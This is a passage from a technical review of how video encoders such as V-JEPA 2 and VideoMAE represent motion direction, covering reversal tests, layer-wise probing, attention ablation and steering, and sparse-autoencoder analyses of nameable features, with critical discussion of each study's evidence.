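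An encoder can depend on frame order without registering the direction of motion. Suppose a descriptor adds up how much a feature changes from each frame to the next. For the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Shuffling the frames into 0, 2, 1, 3 changes the total to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, but playing them backwards as 3, 2, 1, 0 gives 3 again. The descriptor measures the speed and smoothness of the change, so it would treat opening and closing as the same. Shuffling also leaves a clip with no correct answer, so it can only make a model perform worse. A reversed clip usually looks like natural footage and has a definite new answer, so the test can distinguish an encoder that registers the new motion from one that only performs worse on altered clips.

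The VideoMAE and DisMo in this test are the small retrained versions. Alrasheed and colleagues ran a similar reversal test on four released encoders of about equal size, again with an attentive probe. The V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. They scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAE v2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism on a measure of such switches. This agrees with V-JEPA 2's accuracy on opposite actions in TIME's tests.

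Both reversal tests use trained probes rather than cosine similarity. Alrasheed and colleagues also compared a linear probe with nearest neighbours on 600 clips from 30 classes, some of which differ only in direction. The gap between the two methods was largest for the V-JEPA models, which suggests that much of the information a probe can extract from their embeddings has little effect on which clips they match.

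## Where motion is represented inside the network

A cosine search compares only final embeddings, which the network produces after dozens of layers. If motion is easier to extract halfway through the network than at the end, that could help explain why it has so little effect on many matches. It would also suggest a simple fix, taking the embedding from another layer.

### Probing one layer at a time

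Researchers probe a network layer by layer by saving a frozen encoder's tokens after every layer and training a separate probe on each set to predict the same property. For quantities like speed, the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the probe's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. If the score jumps at some layer, the information became easier to extract there.

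A probe's score measures what the probe can extract, which may differ from what the rest of the system uses. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-Video, a video encoder joined to a language model so that it can answer questions. The clips showed one shape moving left, right, up or down. A linear probe on the vision encoder's output identified the direction 99.8% of the time, and probes on the internal state that produces the answer were right about 95% of the time. The model itself picked the right option only 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

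*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) found the same gap for speed. The task was to classify one playback of a clip as faster than, slower than or the same speed as another. A linear probe on the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder was right 86.7% of the time, but a language model trained on captions and ordinary questions scored 33.7%, which is chance. Adding training questions that could be answered only from the change in the clip raised the language model's score to 92.8%. The encoder's weights stayed fixed throughout, so its output must already have contained the information.

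### The rolling balls

Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of the largest VideoMAE v2. They rendered 392 clips, each two thirds of a second long, of a single ball rolling in a straight line across a plain floor, seen from above. The clips combine eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. The ball rolls without friction, so its velocity stays constant. In another 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and accelerates.

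Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but could reliably read its direction only from around layer 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2. The difference likely arises because each patch spans two frames, so even the first layer can register how much the picture changes, and a faster ball changes it more whichever way it rolls.

Joseph and colleagues call this stretch of the network the Physics Emergence Zone, because other abilities appear there too. They tested pairs of clips in which one clip is physically impossible, for instance because an object vanishes. The accuracy of probes at telling the two apart rose from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. Detection of shuffled frames improved at the same depth. Counting objects, classifying still images and naming actions from Something-Something V2 showed no such jump, so the change isn't a general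 rise in what probes can read at this depth.

Direction suddenly became readable from single patches between layers 7 and 8. Earlier layers held some information about direction but encoded it differently in different parts of the frame. A probe trained on one half of the frame worked well on the other half only after this transition. This matters for an embedding made by averaging patches, because averaging best preserves a signal that has the same form in every patch.

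### Motion or a series of positions

A probe may be able to predict direction even if the network doesn't represent motion. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) point out in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* that a network could encode just the ball's position at different times, and the probe could combine those positions to get the direction. They say the rolling-ball study is open to this objection.

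Its clips do seem to allow the shortcut. The fastest balls travel more than 4 metres, and all the balls start within a square 4 metres wide, so a ball that spends most of its clip far to the right has probably been rolling right. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with natural clips. A probe on the image encoder SigLIP distinguished left-to-right from right-to-left movement 97.4% of the time, and the position at the first time step was enough to tell them apart.

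Li and colleagues built a test that position alone can't pass. They rendered 3,000 clips of a white ball on grey, with starting positions spread so widely, including off screen, that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in view at every moment. Let $\psi_t$ be a feature's value at the token containing the ball at time $t$, and let $\tau_t$ be a property of the motion, such as speed. For each clip they computed the covariance

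$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\psi_t-\bar\psi)(\tau_t-\bar\tau).$$

A feature that depends only on the ball's position has the same expected value at every time step, so its $C$ averages zero over many clips. If the average is clearly different from zero, the feature must depend on more than the current frame.

In the final layer, 28.7% of V-JEPA 2's 1,024 axes passed the test, as did 70.3% of VideoMAE's 768 and none of DINOv2's. Both video encoders therefore encode something about motion beyond position. The test can't show exactly what, because an axis that varies with acceleration may be responding to something related. In V-JEPA 2, 254 axes varied with the size of the acceleration, but only two varied with horizontal velocity and four with vertical velocity. The final layer may retain little information about direction, though the test can also miss features. Joseph and colleagues'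 probes may have used a mixture of motion and position.

### Blocking attention to nearby tokens

A transformer's attention heads determine how much information each token takes from every other token. Joseph and colleagues used clips of 16 frames, which become eight time steps. In the emergence zone, they found some heads that draw mostly on tokens nearby in space and time, and others that draw on distant tokens. To test whether the short-range attention matters, they blocked it only in the layers of that zone and scaled up the remaining attention.

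| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible (%) | Image classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Within 6 time steps | 0.80 | 50.8 | 25.6 |

Either small block alone barely affects direction information, but the two together almost eliminate it. Image classification hardly changes, so the blocks haven't disabled the whole network. The amount of blocked attention doesn't explain the loss either, since blocking six time steps, most of the clip, still leaves an R² of 0.80. One explanation is that the encoder finds direction by comparing a place with its surroundings a moment later. With only one block, it can still compare nearby patches at longer intervals or more distant patches at short ones.

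Blocking three time steps reduces accuracy on the possible-or-impossible task to 51.9%, about chance, while the direction score stays at 0.83. So the two abilities depend on attention differently, although they emerge at the same depth.

This is stronger evidence than probing alone, because Joseph and colleagues changed the network's computation and the direction signal disappeared. It shows that the encoder needs nearby attention to make direction readable, but not that later layers use that signal.

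### Weaker motion signals near the output

Joseph and colleagues found that the physical signals peaked in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. They also trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on each layer's output and measured how well its prediction errors indicated impossible events. The middle layers again gave the best results.

Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, found a similar decline for camera movement in the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. They probed the encoder for 15 kinds of camera movement, such as pans and tilts, which were harder to recover in deeper layers. This encoder was built to supply a language model, so the decline isn't limited to V-JEPA 2.

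A broader comparison gives less consistent results. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used one protocol to compare three V-JEPA models, two VideoMAE models and the video generator LTX-Video. They tested whether probes could distinguish plausible from implausible events on two benchmarks, IntPhys2 and MVP. Like Joseph and colleagues, they found that the signal was weakest in early layers and generally strongest in middle to late layers.

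The two teams disagree about V-JEPA 2's last layer. Punzo and colleagues tried three kinds of probe on each benchmark, and the last layer performed best in five of the six combinations. Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because both teams tested a version with about a billion parameters. But they used different benchmarks and scores, and Punzo and colleagues sampled only four depths (25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the network), which is too coarse to locate a transition at one third of the network's depth.

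Some of the results are also noisy. IntPhys2 had only 51 test scenes, and V-JEPA 2's best score there, 66.0%, had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. MVP had 989 test pairs and much smaller variation, so the last layer's advantage is more convincing there.

The choice of probe made a large difference. On MVP, V-JEPA 2 got both clips of a pair right 47.9% of the time with a linear probe and 94.4% with an attentive one. When Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probes on random labels, accuracy fell to about chance, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the probes' success. But for V-JEPA 2.1 on IntPhys2, shuffling the frames changed neither the linear nor the attentive score. Judging plausibility evidently doesn't always require the order of events, so the disagreement about the last layer may not extend to motion direction, which the study didn't test.

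Matching normally uses the last layer. Huberman and colleagues, for example, took patch features from the last layer in all their experiments with SemanticMoments. If direction is clearer in the middle of V-JEPA 2, a search could use a middle layer without retraining. That layer still might not match clips better by motion, because appearance could have even more weight there. Running the SimMotion triplets at every layer, and ranking by cosine, would show whether it does.

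### A ring of directions

An angle is awkward to represent as one number, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. The usual solution is to represent direction $\theta$ by the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which is a point on a circle. Both numbers are necessary, because the cosine alone is zero both for a ball moving straight up and for one moving straight down.

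Joseph and colleagues found a ring like this in V-JEPA 2. They looked at units in the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, and fitted each unit's activity $y$ with

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c\cos\theta + \beta_s\sin\theta.$$

At layer 8, a formula for a smooth wave that peaks at one preferred direction fitted most units well, and their preferred directions covered the full circle. At layer 0 the preferences were weak and disorganised. Neuroscientists call an arrangement like the one at layer 8 a population code, because the direction depends on the pattern across many units rather than on any single unit. Cells in the primate visual cortex represent movement in a similar way. Joseph and colleagues found no comparable ring for speed.

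But changing an embedding's position on this ring had little effect on the direction a probe read from it. The researchers concluded that the ring is only part of the representation, and tried to find out how many dimensions the rest takes up.

### Removing a direction and training again

Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ from a layer's activations, which have 1,024 numbers each in the 24-layer model.
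2. Find the part of the space that the probe uses. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's weights, replace the activations $X$ with $X - XQQ^{\top}$. The probe now has nothing left to read.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does little better than chance.

Probes for direction failed only after about 40 to 50 removals in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output. If only one small part of the space contained the direction, the second probe would have failed. Probes for telling possible from impossible events failed after about 20 removals.

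These counts are rough. The paper's appendix lists between 62 and 136 dimensions for direction from layer 3 to layer 19, partly because each removal takes out two dimensions, one for the sine and one for the cosine. It lists exactly 400 for each of the last four layers, which looks more like a limit on the number of probes than a measurement. The R² at which removal stops also varies, from 0.3 in one analysis to 0.1 in another.

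The accuracy of successive probes followed a sawtooth pattern for direction but not for speed. Joseph and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of paired sine and cosine features. That interpretation would make sense if each step removed one member of a pair, but they describe each step as removing both.

### Steering the direction

Joseph and colleagues next altered the activations at layer 8 so that balls moving in any of the eight directions would appear to move at 90°. Changing them along a single probe axis left an average error of more than 80°, about the same as making no change, while changing them along all the probe axes together reduced the error to below 0.5°.

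A simple model shows why a partial change has so little effect. Suppose 20 sine-and-cosine pairs all represent a ball moving at 0°, and a probe adds them up. Changing one pair to 90° gives a total of $19(1,0) + 1(0,1) = (19,1)$, which points at only 3°. Changing ten gives 45°, and changing 19 gives 87°. The ring acts like one of these pairs, because the others still represent the old direction after it has moved.

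The 0.5° figure probably overstates the control. The method calculates the change that makes its own probes predict 90°, so a tiny error on those probes is almost guaranteed. For a fairer test, Joseph and colleagues built the change from one set of clips and measured its effect with a new probe trained on different clips. The error was 82.9° without steering, above 50° with one to five steering probes, and 11.9° with 20. The general finding therefore holds on new clips, but with a larger error.

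In this test, the altered activations go to a probe at the same layer and don't continue through the network. The result shows that separately trained probes decode the same new direction. It is still unknown whether V-JEPA 2's later layers would process the clip as if the ball were moving that way, or whether the clip would get different matches.

### Separate dimensions or redundant copies

Removing two well-chosen dimensions is always enough to make direction unreadable to a linear probe that minimises squared error, however the network has encoded it. A count of 40 or 50 removals therefore doesn't show that the model uses that many dimensions for direction. The reason comes from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing information from embeddings. A linear probe does no better than a constant guess exactly when every number in the embedding has zero covariance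 with the target. Erasing a target therefore only requires removing its covariances with the embedding, which take up at most one dimension for each number in the target. The theorem is about class labels, but the argument also works for the sine and cosine of direction with this kind of probe.

Repeated removal takes more steps because each step removes the direction of a probe's weights, which can differ from the direction of the covariances. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is unrelated variation of the same size.

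- The best probe calculates $x_1 - x_2 = s$ and has an R² of 1.
- Removing that probe's weights leaves only $x_1 + x_2 = s + 2n$. A second probe can still read some of the signal, with an R² of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.
- The covariance method removes $x_1$ instead, because only $x_1$ varies with the signal. That leaves $n$, and the R² is 0 after one step.

There is only one signal here, but repeated removal gives a count of two dimensions if it stops at an R² of 0.1 and one if it stops at 0.3. True copies can also raise the count, because if two numbers in the embedding are identical, a probe may use only one and leave the other for the next probe. The number of removals therefore measures how many times a probe can recover direction, but it can't by itself distinguish copies from the remains of one mixed signal.

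The number of removals needed also depends on how well probes could read the information at the start. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, applied repeated removal to a small VideoMAE, using the same kind of impossible events. Accuracy fell to chance after only two or three removals, but the first probe was only 70.1% accurate. Joseph and colleagues' probes started at up to 95% and took about 20 removals to reach chance, so the smaller model may have had less information for the probes to find.

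Alam also steered the small model's apparent judgement by adding a single vector. This worked at layer 5 or earlier and never at later layers. However, he measured the effect at layer 5, and a vector added later can't affect a layer that has already run, so the result doesn't show that the judgement is located at layer 5.

Kim and colleagues' language model provides better evidence that direction is spread out, because it uses direction to answer questions. After extra training, the model answered 98.5% of one set of direction questions correctly and 98.9% of a set about changes in speed. They then removed 24 dimensions from every visual token, choosing the eight with the largest average responses to each of doubling a clip's speed, reversing it and mirroring it. Accuracy fell to 63.0% on the speed questions but only to 96.9% on the direction questions, even though the removed dimensions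 included those most closely tied to direction. Position may again explain some of this, since it can reveal direction.

A system can also contain features that clearly respond to motion without depending on them. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks tokens into many separate features, to find 62 motion-related features in V-JEPA 2's final layer. Erasing them reduced accuracy on Something-Something V2 from 68.1% to 57.8%. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen features reduced it slightly more, to 56.2%.

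### Beyond toy balls

Rolling balls cover a small part of what people mean by motion. They move in straight lines under a fixed camera, in directions 45° apart. A limp or a waltz has no single direction, so we can't assume that such movements become readable at the same layer or that their representations form a ring.

Joseph and colleagues also tested a harder case, the CLEVRER dataset, in which several objects of different shapes and colours move and collide. Direction again became easier to read out about a third of the way up the network, but the R² for individual objects stayed below about 0.4, compared with 0.97 for the single ball.

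The transition is also less clear in smaller models. Joseph and colleagues found no reliable jump for impossible events in the smaller versions of VideoMAE v2. In Alam's small VideoMAE, the best layer was hardly better than the first (70.1% versus 69.8%).

All the encoders in the rolling-ball study learned by predicting hidden parts of a clip, and models trained for other purposes may organise motion differently. In LTX-Video, which learns by removing noise, Punzo and colleagues found the strongest plausibility signal near the middle of the network. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies recurrent models, which predict the future one step at a time from a running internal state. It makes one compact change to that state and tests whether the model can continue the altered future by itself. This is a stricter test of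 control than reading a probe at the same layer, and nobody has yet reported a comparable test for the direction code in V-JEPA 2.

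## Breaking embeddings into nameable features

If V-JEPA 2 spreads the direction of motion over many dimensions, no single number in its embedding is likely to mean "moving left". The same is probably true of most things people would want to name. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) describe units in the image encoder CLIP that respond to objects as unrelated as mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is that networks represent more things than they have dimensions, so the directions in the embedding space that stand for those things overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions. If this worked, we could explain a match by saying that both clips show a hand pushing something, instead of listing the numbers that are large in both.

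### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns from the tokens of a frozen encoder. It rewrites each token as a combination of a few features, which it picks from a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions. For a token $x$, it calculates

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b.$$

The matrix $W_e$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the surviving features, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to reduce the error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. Because only $k$ features can be active at once, the error is lower when a few directions can describe much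 of the token.

Suppose each token is a pair of numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Only one feature may be active per token, the offsets are zero, and each score is the dot product of the token with the feature's direction. The token (3, 4) scores 3, 4 and 5, so only C stays active, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). One feature describes the token exactly, where the original axes needed two numbers. Training does not produce a name for C, so a person has to look at the clips where C is strongest and decide what they have in common.

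For these features to count as an explanation, people should agree on a feature's name, and the name should predict which new clips activate it. The feature should also stay on while the thing it names is present, and changing the feature should change the output. Li and colleagues' work on V-JEPA 2 shows why this last condition matters. Erasing motion features from the model reduced accuracy no more than erasing random ones.

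### Concepts as regions of space and time

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, looked for nameable parts of video networks without a sparse autoencoder. Their method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), has four steps:

1. Run 30 videos through the network and save the vectors inside each attention head.
2. Within each video, group neighbouring tokens that have similar vectors into about a dozen connected regions of space and time. One region might follow a hand through the clip.
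3. Average the vectors in each region and cluster these averages across all the videos. Each cluster is a concept.
4. Rank the concepts by how much worse the network performs without them.

Removing a single concept usually makes little difference, because transformers tolerate small disturbances to their attention layers. Kowal and colleagues therefore removed large random sets of concepts, at least 4,000 times, and gave concept $i$ the score

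$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k:\, i\in S_k}(A - A_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of sets, $A$ is the performance of the intact network and $A_k$ its performance without set $S_k$. A concept scores highly if performance tends to drop whenever it is missing.

The ranking seems to reflect what the network uses. Removing the lowest-ranked third of VideoMAE's attention heads raised its accuracy on six classes of spilling actions from 37.1% to 41.4%.

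Kowal and colleagues then compared four networks: two versions of VideoMAE, a video and text model called InternVideo, and TCOW, which tracks objects even while they are hidden. They found 40 groups of four concepts, one from each network, that covered much the same parts of the videos. The shared area averaged 17.1% of the total area the four concepts covered. This figure is partly a result of the search keeping only groups above 15%, but it is still far above the 0.6% average for all possible groups.

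Concepts in early layers mostly marked positions in the frame. Middle-layer concepts followed objects and, in every network except TCOW, hands. Late layers had concepts for events, such as one for a container just before something drops into it. The version of VideoMAE trained without labels also had event concepts.

The researchers watched the highlighted regions and wrote these descriptions themselves. For TCOW, they could also check some concepts against known answers. The best concepts overlapped the true containers by 73.8% and the objects in front by 69.7%, but the tracked object itself by only 19.2%.

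VTCD is less suited to visual style and camera movement. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with concepts that aren't confined to one place, and a colour grade or a pan covers the whole frame. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, that if the highlighted region follows a baseball player, the viewer can't tell whether the network used the twist of the torso or the jersey.

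### Features that switch off too soon

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from DINOv2 and VideoMAE. Each autoencoder represented a token's 768 numbers with 64 active features from a dictionary of 6,144. Most of the results come from 10,000 clips from Something-Something V2.

To measure whether features persist, they correlated each feature's values in one frame with its values in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's original numbers and 0.277 for the sparse features, a drop of 36%. They attribute the drop to the TopK step, which handles each token separately and can pick different features after a tiny change, as the three-feature dictionary shows.

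| Frame | Token | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 4) | 1.5 | 4 | 4.1 | C |
| 2 | (1.2, 4) | 1.2 | 4 | 3.92 | B |

The two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but their sparse codes, (0, 0, 4.1) and (0, 4, 0), have a cosine similarity of zero. With 64 active features instead of one, a small change in a token would normally replace only some of them. But a feature such as "hand pushing object" could still disappear for a frame while the hand is still pushing.

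Smoothing the features over time after training didn't solve the problem. The best setting raised the correlation only to 0.280, and a linear probe's accuracy at naming the action fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. Dokme and Vishwanath had more success with a contrastive loss during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_{t,p},\, z_{t+1,p})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(z_{t,p},\, z_{t+1,j})/\tau\big)}.$$

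This raises the similarity between the sparse codes for position $p$ in consecutive frames, relative to their similarity to the codes for other patches $j$. Some versions also use a nested dictionary, in which the first fifth of the features is trained to reconstruct the token by itself.

| Version, on DINOv2 | Variation reconstructed (R²) | Frame-to-frame correlation | Action probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
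| Original numbers | – | 0.435 | 17.4 |
| Standard sparse features | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
| With loss and nested dictionary | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4 |
| The same, tuned for consistency | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

The contrastive loss alone recovers only a little of the lost consistency. Exceeding the original consistency also requires the nested dictionary, and that version reconstructs only 28% of the variation in the tokens, compared with 45% for the standard version. More consistent features are easier to follow, but they leave more of the embedding unexplained, and the unexplained part may be what made two clips match.

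The loss may also favour static things, because it compares the same position in successive frames. A feature for a wall satisfies it easily, but a feature for a moving hand has to switch off at each patch the hand leaves. Most cameras in Something-Something V2 stay still. On Kinetics, where they move more, the probe was right 30.5% of the time with the contrastive features and 33.3% with DINOv2's original numbers. Dokme and Vishwanath suggest using optical flow to pair patches that show the same object, but they didn't test this.

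### What happens when features are removed

Dokme and Vishwanath also tested whether the features affect a prediction. They trained a probe on all the features, then set the ten with the largest probe weights to zero, without retraining. With the contrastive version, accuracy fell 9.3 points, from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features did not lower it. With the standard version, removing the top ten lowered accuracy by only one point, so the contrastive loss seems to concentrate the information the probe uses in fewer features.

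The random control is weak. Only about 1% of the dictionary is active on any token, so ten random features may contribute little to most clips whatever they represent. A better comparison would use ten random features that are active as often as the top ten. The losses also don't grow steadily as more features are removed. Removing the top 100 left the probe at 16.1%, higher than after removing ten, which Dokme and Vishwanath attribute to positive and negative weights interacting. The test also measures only the probe's answer. Nobody removed the features from the embedding and checked whether DINOv2 then matched different clips.

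Pach and colleagues changed single features in CLIP's tokens for still images, then passed the tokens to a language model that describes pictures. Increasing a "pencil" feature made the model write about pencils when given only a blank white image, and suppressing a "knife" feature made it leave knives out of a description. An equivalent test for matching would be to suppress a feature in a query clip and record which clips drop out of the results.

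A good probe score doesn't show that the features mean anything, either. As a control, Dokme and Vishwanath gave one autoencoder a dictionary of random directions and trained only the part that chooses among them. This autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings much worse than the one with a learned dictionary, but the probe was right almost as often, 19.6% of the time compared with 19.7%.

### When the judge of similarity is another embedding

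Researchers score features automatically because there are thousands of them, too many to inspect by hand. Pach and colleagues proposed the MonoSemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. It averages the cosine similarity between pairs of images' embeddings, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. The embeddings come from an image encoder, which was DINOv2 when they scored CLIP's features.

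Dokme and Vishwanath first scored each encoder's features using that same encoder. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37, which would make VideoMAE's look far easier to interpret. When they used CLIP to score both, every version got about 0.68.

The measure used to score the features was flawed because it was itself an embedding similarity. If an encoder's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction, so that any two clips have a cosine similarity of 0.97, a feature that responds to clips at random will also score 0.97. VideoMAE's scores fit this pattern, since all six versions of its dictionary scored between 0.969 and 0.974.

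Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that the two encoders' features are equally focused on single concepts. This conclusion may be too strong, because the CLIP scores fall in a narrow range, from 0.668 to 0.683. Most Something-Something clips show hands and household objects, so 0.68 could be typical for any two clips in the dataset. Scoring random groups of clips would show how much of the similarity comes from the features.

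Scoring features by the CLIP similarity of their strongest clips may undervalue those that respond to motion. CLIP4Clip, which is built on CLIP, did badly on SimMotion when the moving subject changed. A feature that responds to anything moving from left to right might have a toy car, a cup and a hand in its strongest clips. These clips would have low CLIP similarity, so the feature would score lower than one for brown tables, even though it is just as easy to name. Scores based on TIME, which receives only point tracks, would have the opposite bias.

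Human judgements support the score only for photographs. Pach and colleagues showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases overall, in 93.5% when the two sets' scores were far apart, and in 55.7% when they were close. The participants were not asked to name any features, and they saw only still images.

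Dokme and Vishwanath also used a measure that doesn't depend on an embedding. For each of 50 features, they took the eight clips that activated it most strongly and counted how many shared the most common action label. The average was 1.36 out of eight for the standard dictionary and 1.74 for the best version, where the minimum is one. Few of these features therefore correspond to a single action. The others could still represent something else, such as the flat surfaces that activated one feature whether people were holding, pushing or pouring things.

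### Sixteen thousand features in V-JEPA 2

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) applied the method to V-JEPA 2, using 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection filmed by people wearing cameras. In half of the clips, an object changes state, for example by changing shape. The dictionary had 16,384 features, with 32 active for each 1,024-number token, and reconstructed 71% of the variation.

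A linear classifier then predicted whether a clip contained a change. Its AUROC was 0.751 with the sparse features and 0.702 with the original dense vectors. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random clip with a change above a random clip without one. The sparse classifier had 16 times as many inputs and a different training procedure, and the result comes from a single split of the data, so it is hard to say how much the features themselves contributed.

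To find features worth naming, Tjitrahardja looked for those that were more active around the moment when the change began than in the rest of the clip. For each of the ten with the largest difference, Tjitrahardja then reviewed five clips. Five features received a tentative description:

- manipulation of a nearby object or material
- repositioning of an object in the hand
- a hand approaching before contact
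- a hand applying force
- a downward movement of a hand-held object or tool

The other five were ambiguous. Even the descriptions that held up may partly reflect how the clips were chosen, since every clip contained a state change and the feature peaked close to it. In first-person video, hands are usually working on an object at that moment, so five clips chosen this way for any feature might also suggest "manipulation of a nearby object". Reviewing random features in the same way, without telling the reviewer which ones were random, would test this.

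The timing evidence is weak too. Across clips, the time when a feature peaked had a correlation of at most 0.15 with the time of the change. Tjitrahardja didn't remove any features to see what depended on them, and writes that the results do not yet show that features detect single kinds of state change.

### Testing a name

Part of the difficulty is that encoders like V-JEPA 2 have no decoder that produces pixels, so researchers can't simply turn an internal vector back into a picture and look at it, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out. For an image encoder trained with text, *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names features by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which activate each feature most. One feature responds to British currency, buildings and food, and to the names of British cities. V-JEPA 2 has no text encoder, so this method can't be applied to it directly,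 and many movements may have no word that names them.

People can test a feature's name, whatever its source. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) showed 32 participants the five images that most activated a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted. Participants chose between the feature's own label, a label from a competing method, a random label and "none of the above". This tests names much more directly than asking whether images look alike. A test of motion features should use clips with different subjects and backgrounds, because otherwise participants could pick the right label from a still. Neither of the 2026 studies of sparse video features ran such a test.

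A name is also of little use if the feature disappears when the autoencoder is retrained. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 several times, changing only the random seed, and found that the dictionaries had a cosine stability of only about 0.5. It proposed a new design and reported that it was more stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the comparison couldn't show this, because every run of the new design started from the same dictionary.

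*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) is more hopeful, finding that the features that recur across runs carry most of the useful signal. The other features differ from run to run, but together they occupy much the same region of the space each time. The ring of motion directions in V-JEPA 2 might behave this way, because any two perpendicular axes describe a circle equally well. One run could find "left" and "up" while another finds two diagonals, so it would make more sense to name the whole plane "direction of movement" than to name either axis.

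### Choosing the concepts in advance

Lee and colleagues avoid the search for names by building the concepts into an action classifier called DANCE. A frozen video encoder produces a vector $x$, a first layer turns it into concept scores, and a second layer uses only those scores to name the action:

$$q = W_C\, x, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_A\, q).$$

A concept's contribution to a predicted action is its score multiplied by its weight for that action. Each concept describes a motion, an object or a scene. The language model GPT-4o lists objects and scenes typical of each action, and a model trained on videos and text estimates how strongly each one appears in a clip.

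Lee and colleagues derive the motion concepts from people's poses rather than from words. They pick out short moments from the training videos and use a pose estimator to represent the person in each as a moving set of joints. They then cluster these pose sequences and treat each cluster as a concept, which they display as a moving stick figure. A training video counts as containing a concept if any of its selected moments falls in that cluster.

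The table gives the accuracy on four collections of human actions. The model in the second row uses the same object and scene concepts as DANCE, but its motion concepts are text descriptions written by GPT-4o.

| Classifier | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 89.7 | 97.8 | 73.5 | 88.4 |
| Motion concepts in words | 89.9 | 97.7 | 65.3 | 83.7 |
| DANCE, motion concepts as poses | 91.1 | 98.1 | 70.7 | 87.5 |

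DANCE loses 2.8 points on HAA-100 and 0.9 on UCF-101, and gains slightly on the other two collections. Describing the motion in words loses many more points on the two harder collections, so the pose sequences seem to preserve something about movement that the descriptions leave out.

People also found the poses easier to understand. Lee and colleagues showed participants a concept with six clips that activated it and asked how well the concept matched the movement. The stick-figure poses averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o's descriptions and 3.4 for attributes written by experts. People may therefore understand a motion feature that has no good name, as long as it can be shown.

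But the motion scores aren't guaranteed to come from motion. The poses supply labels for training, and after that the first layer has to predict the concept from the encoder's ordinary vector. If every "swing" in the training set takes place on a baseball field, grass and a helmet may be enough to activate the swing concept. The paper gives one example that is slight evidence the scores do depend on motion. When a clip of a bow was played backwards, the classifier's answer changed to a burpee, with a standing-up movement as evidence. Running SimMotion's triplets through the concept layer would be a stronger check.

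Some evidence suggests that the concepts still work when the scene changes. On videos with altered backgrounds, DANCE detected the right movement in volleyball spikes but gave it a weight of zero. Setting that weight to 1 by hand corrected 98 mistakes and introduced one. This kind of repair is possible only because the layer has separate, understandable parts.

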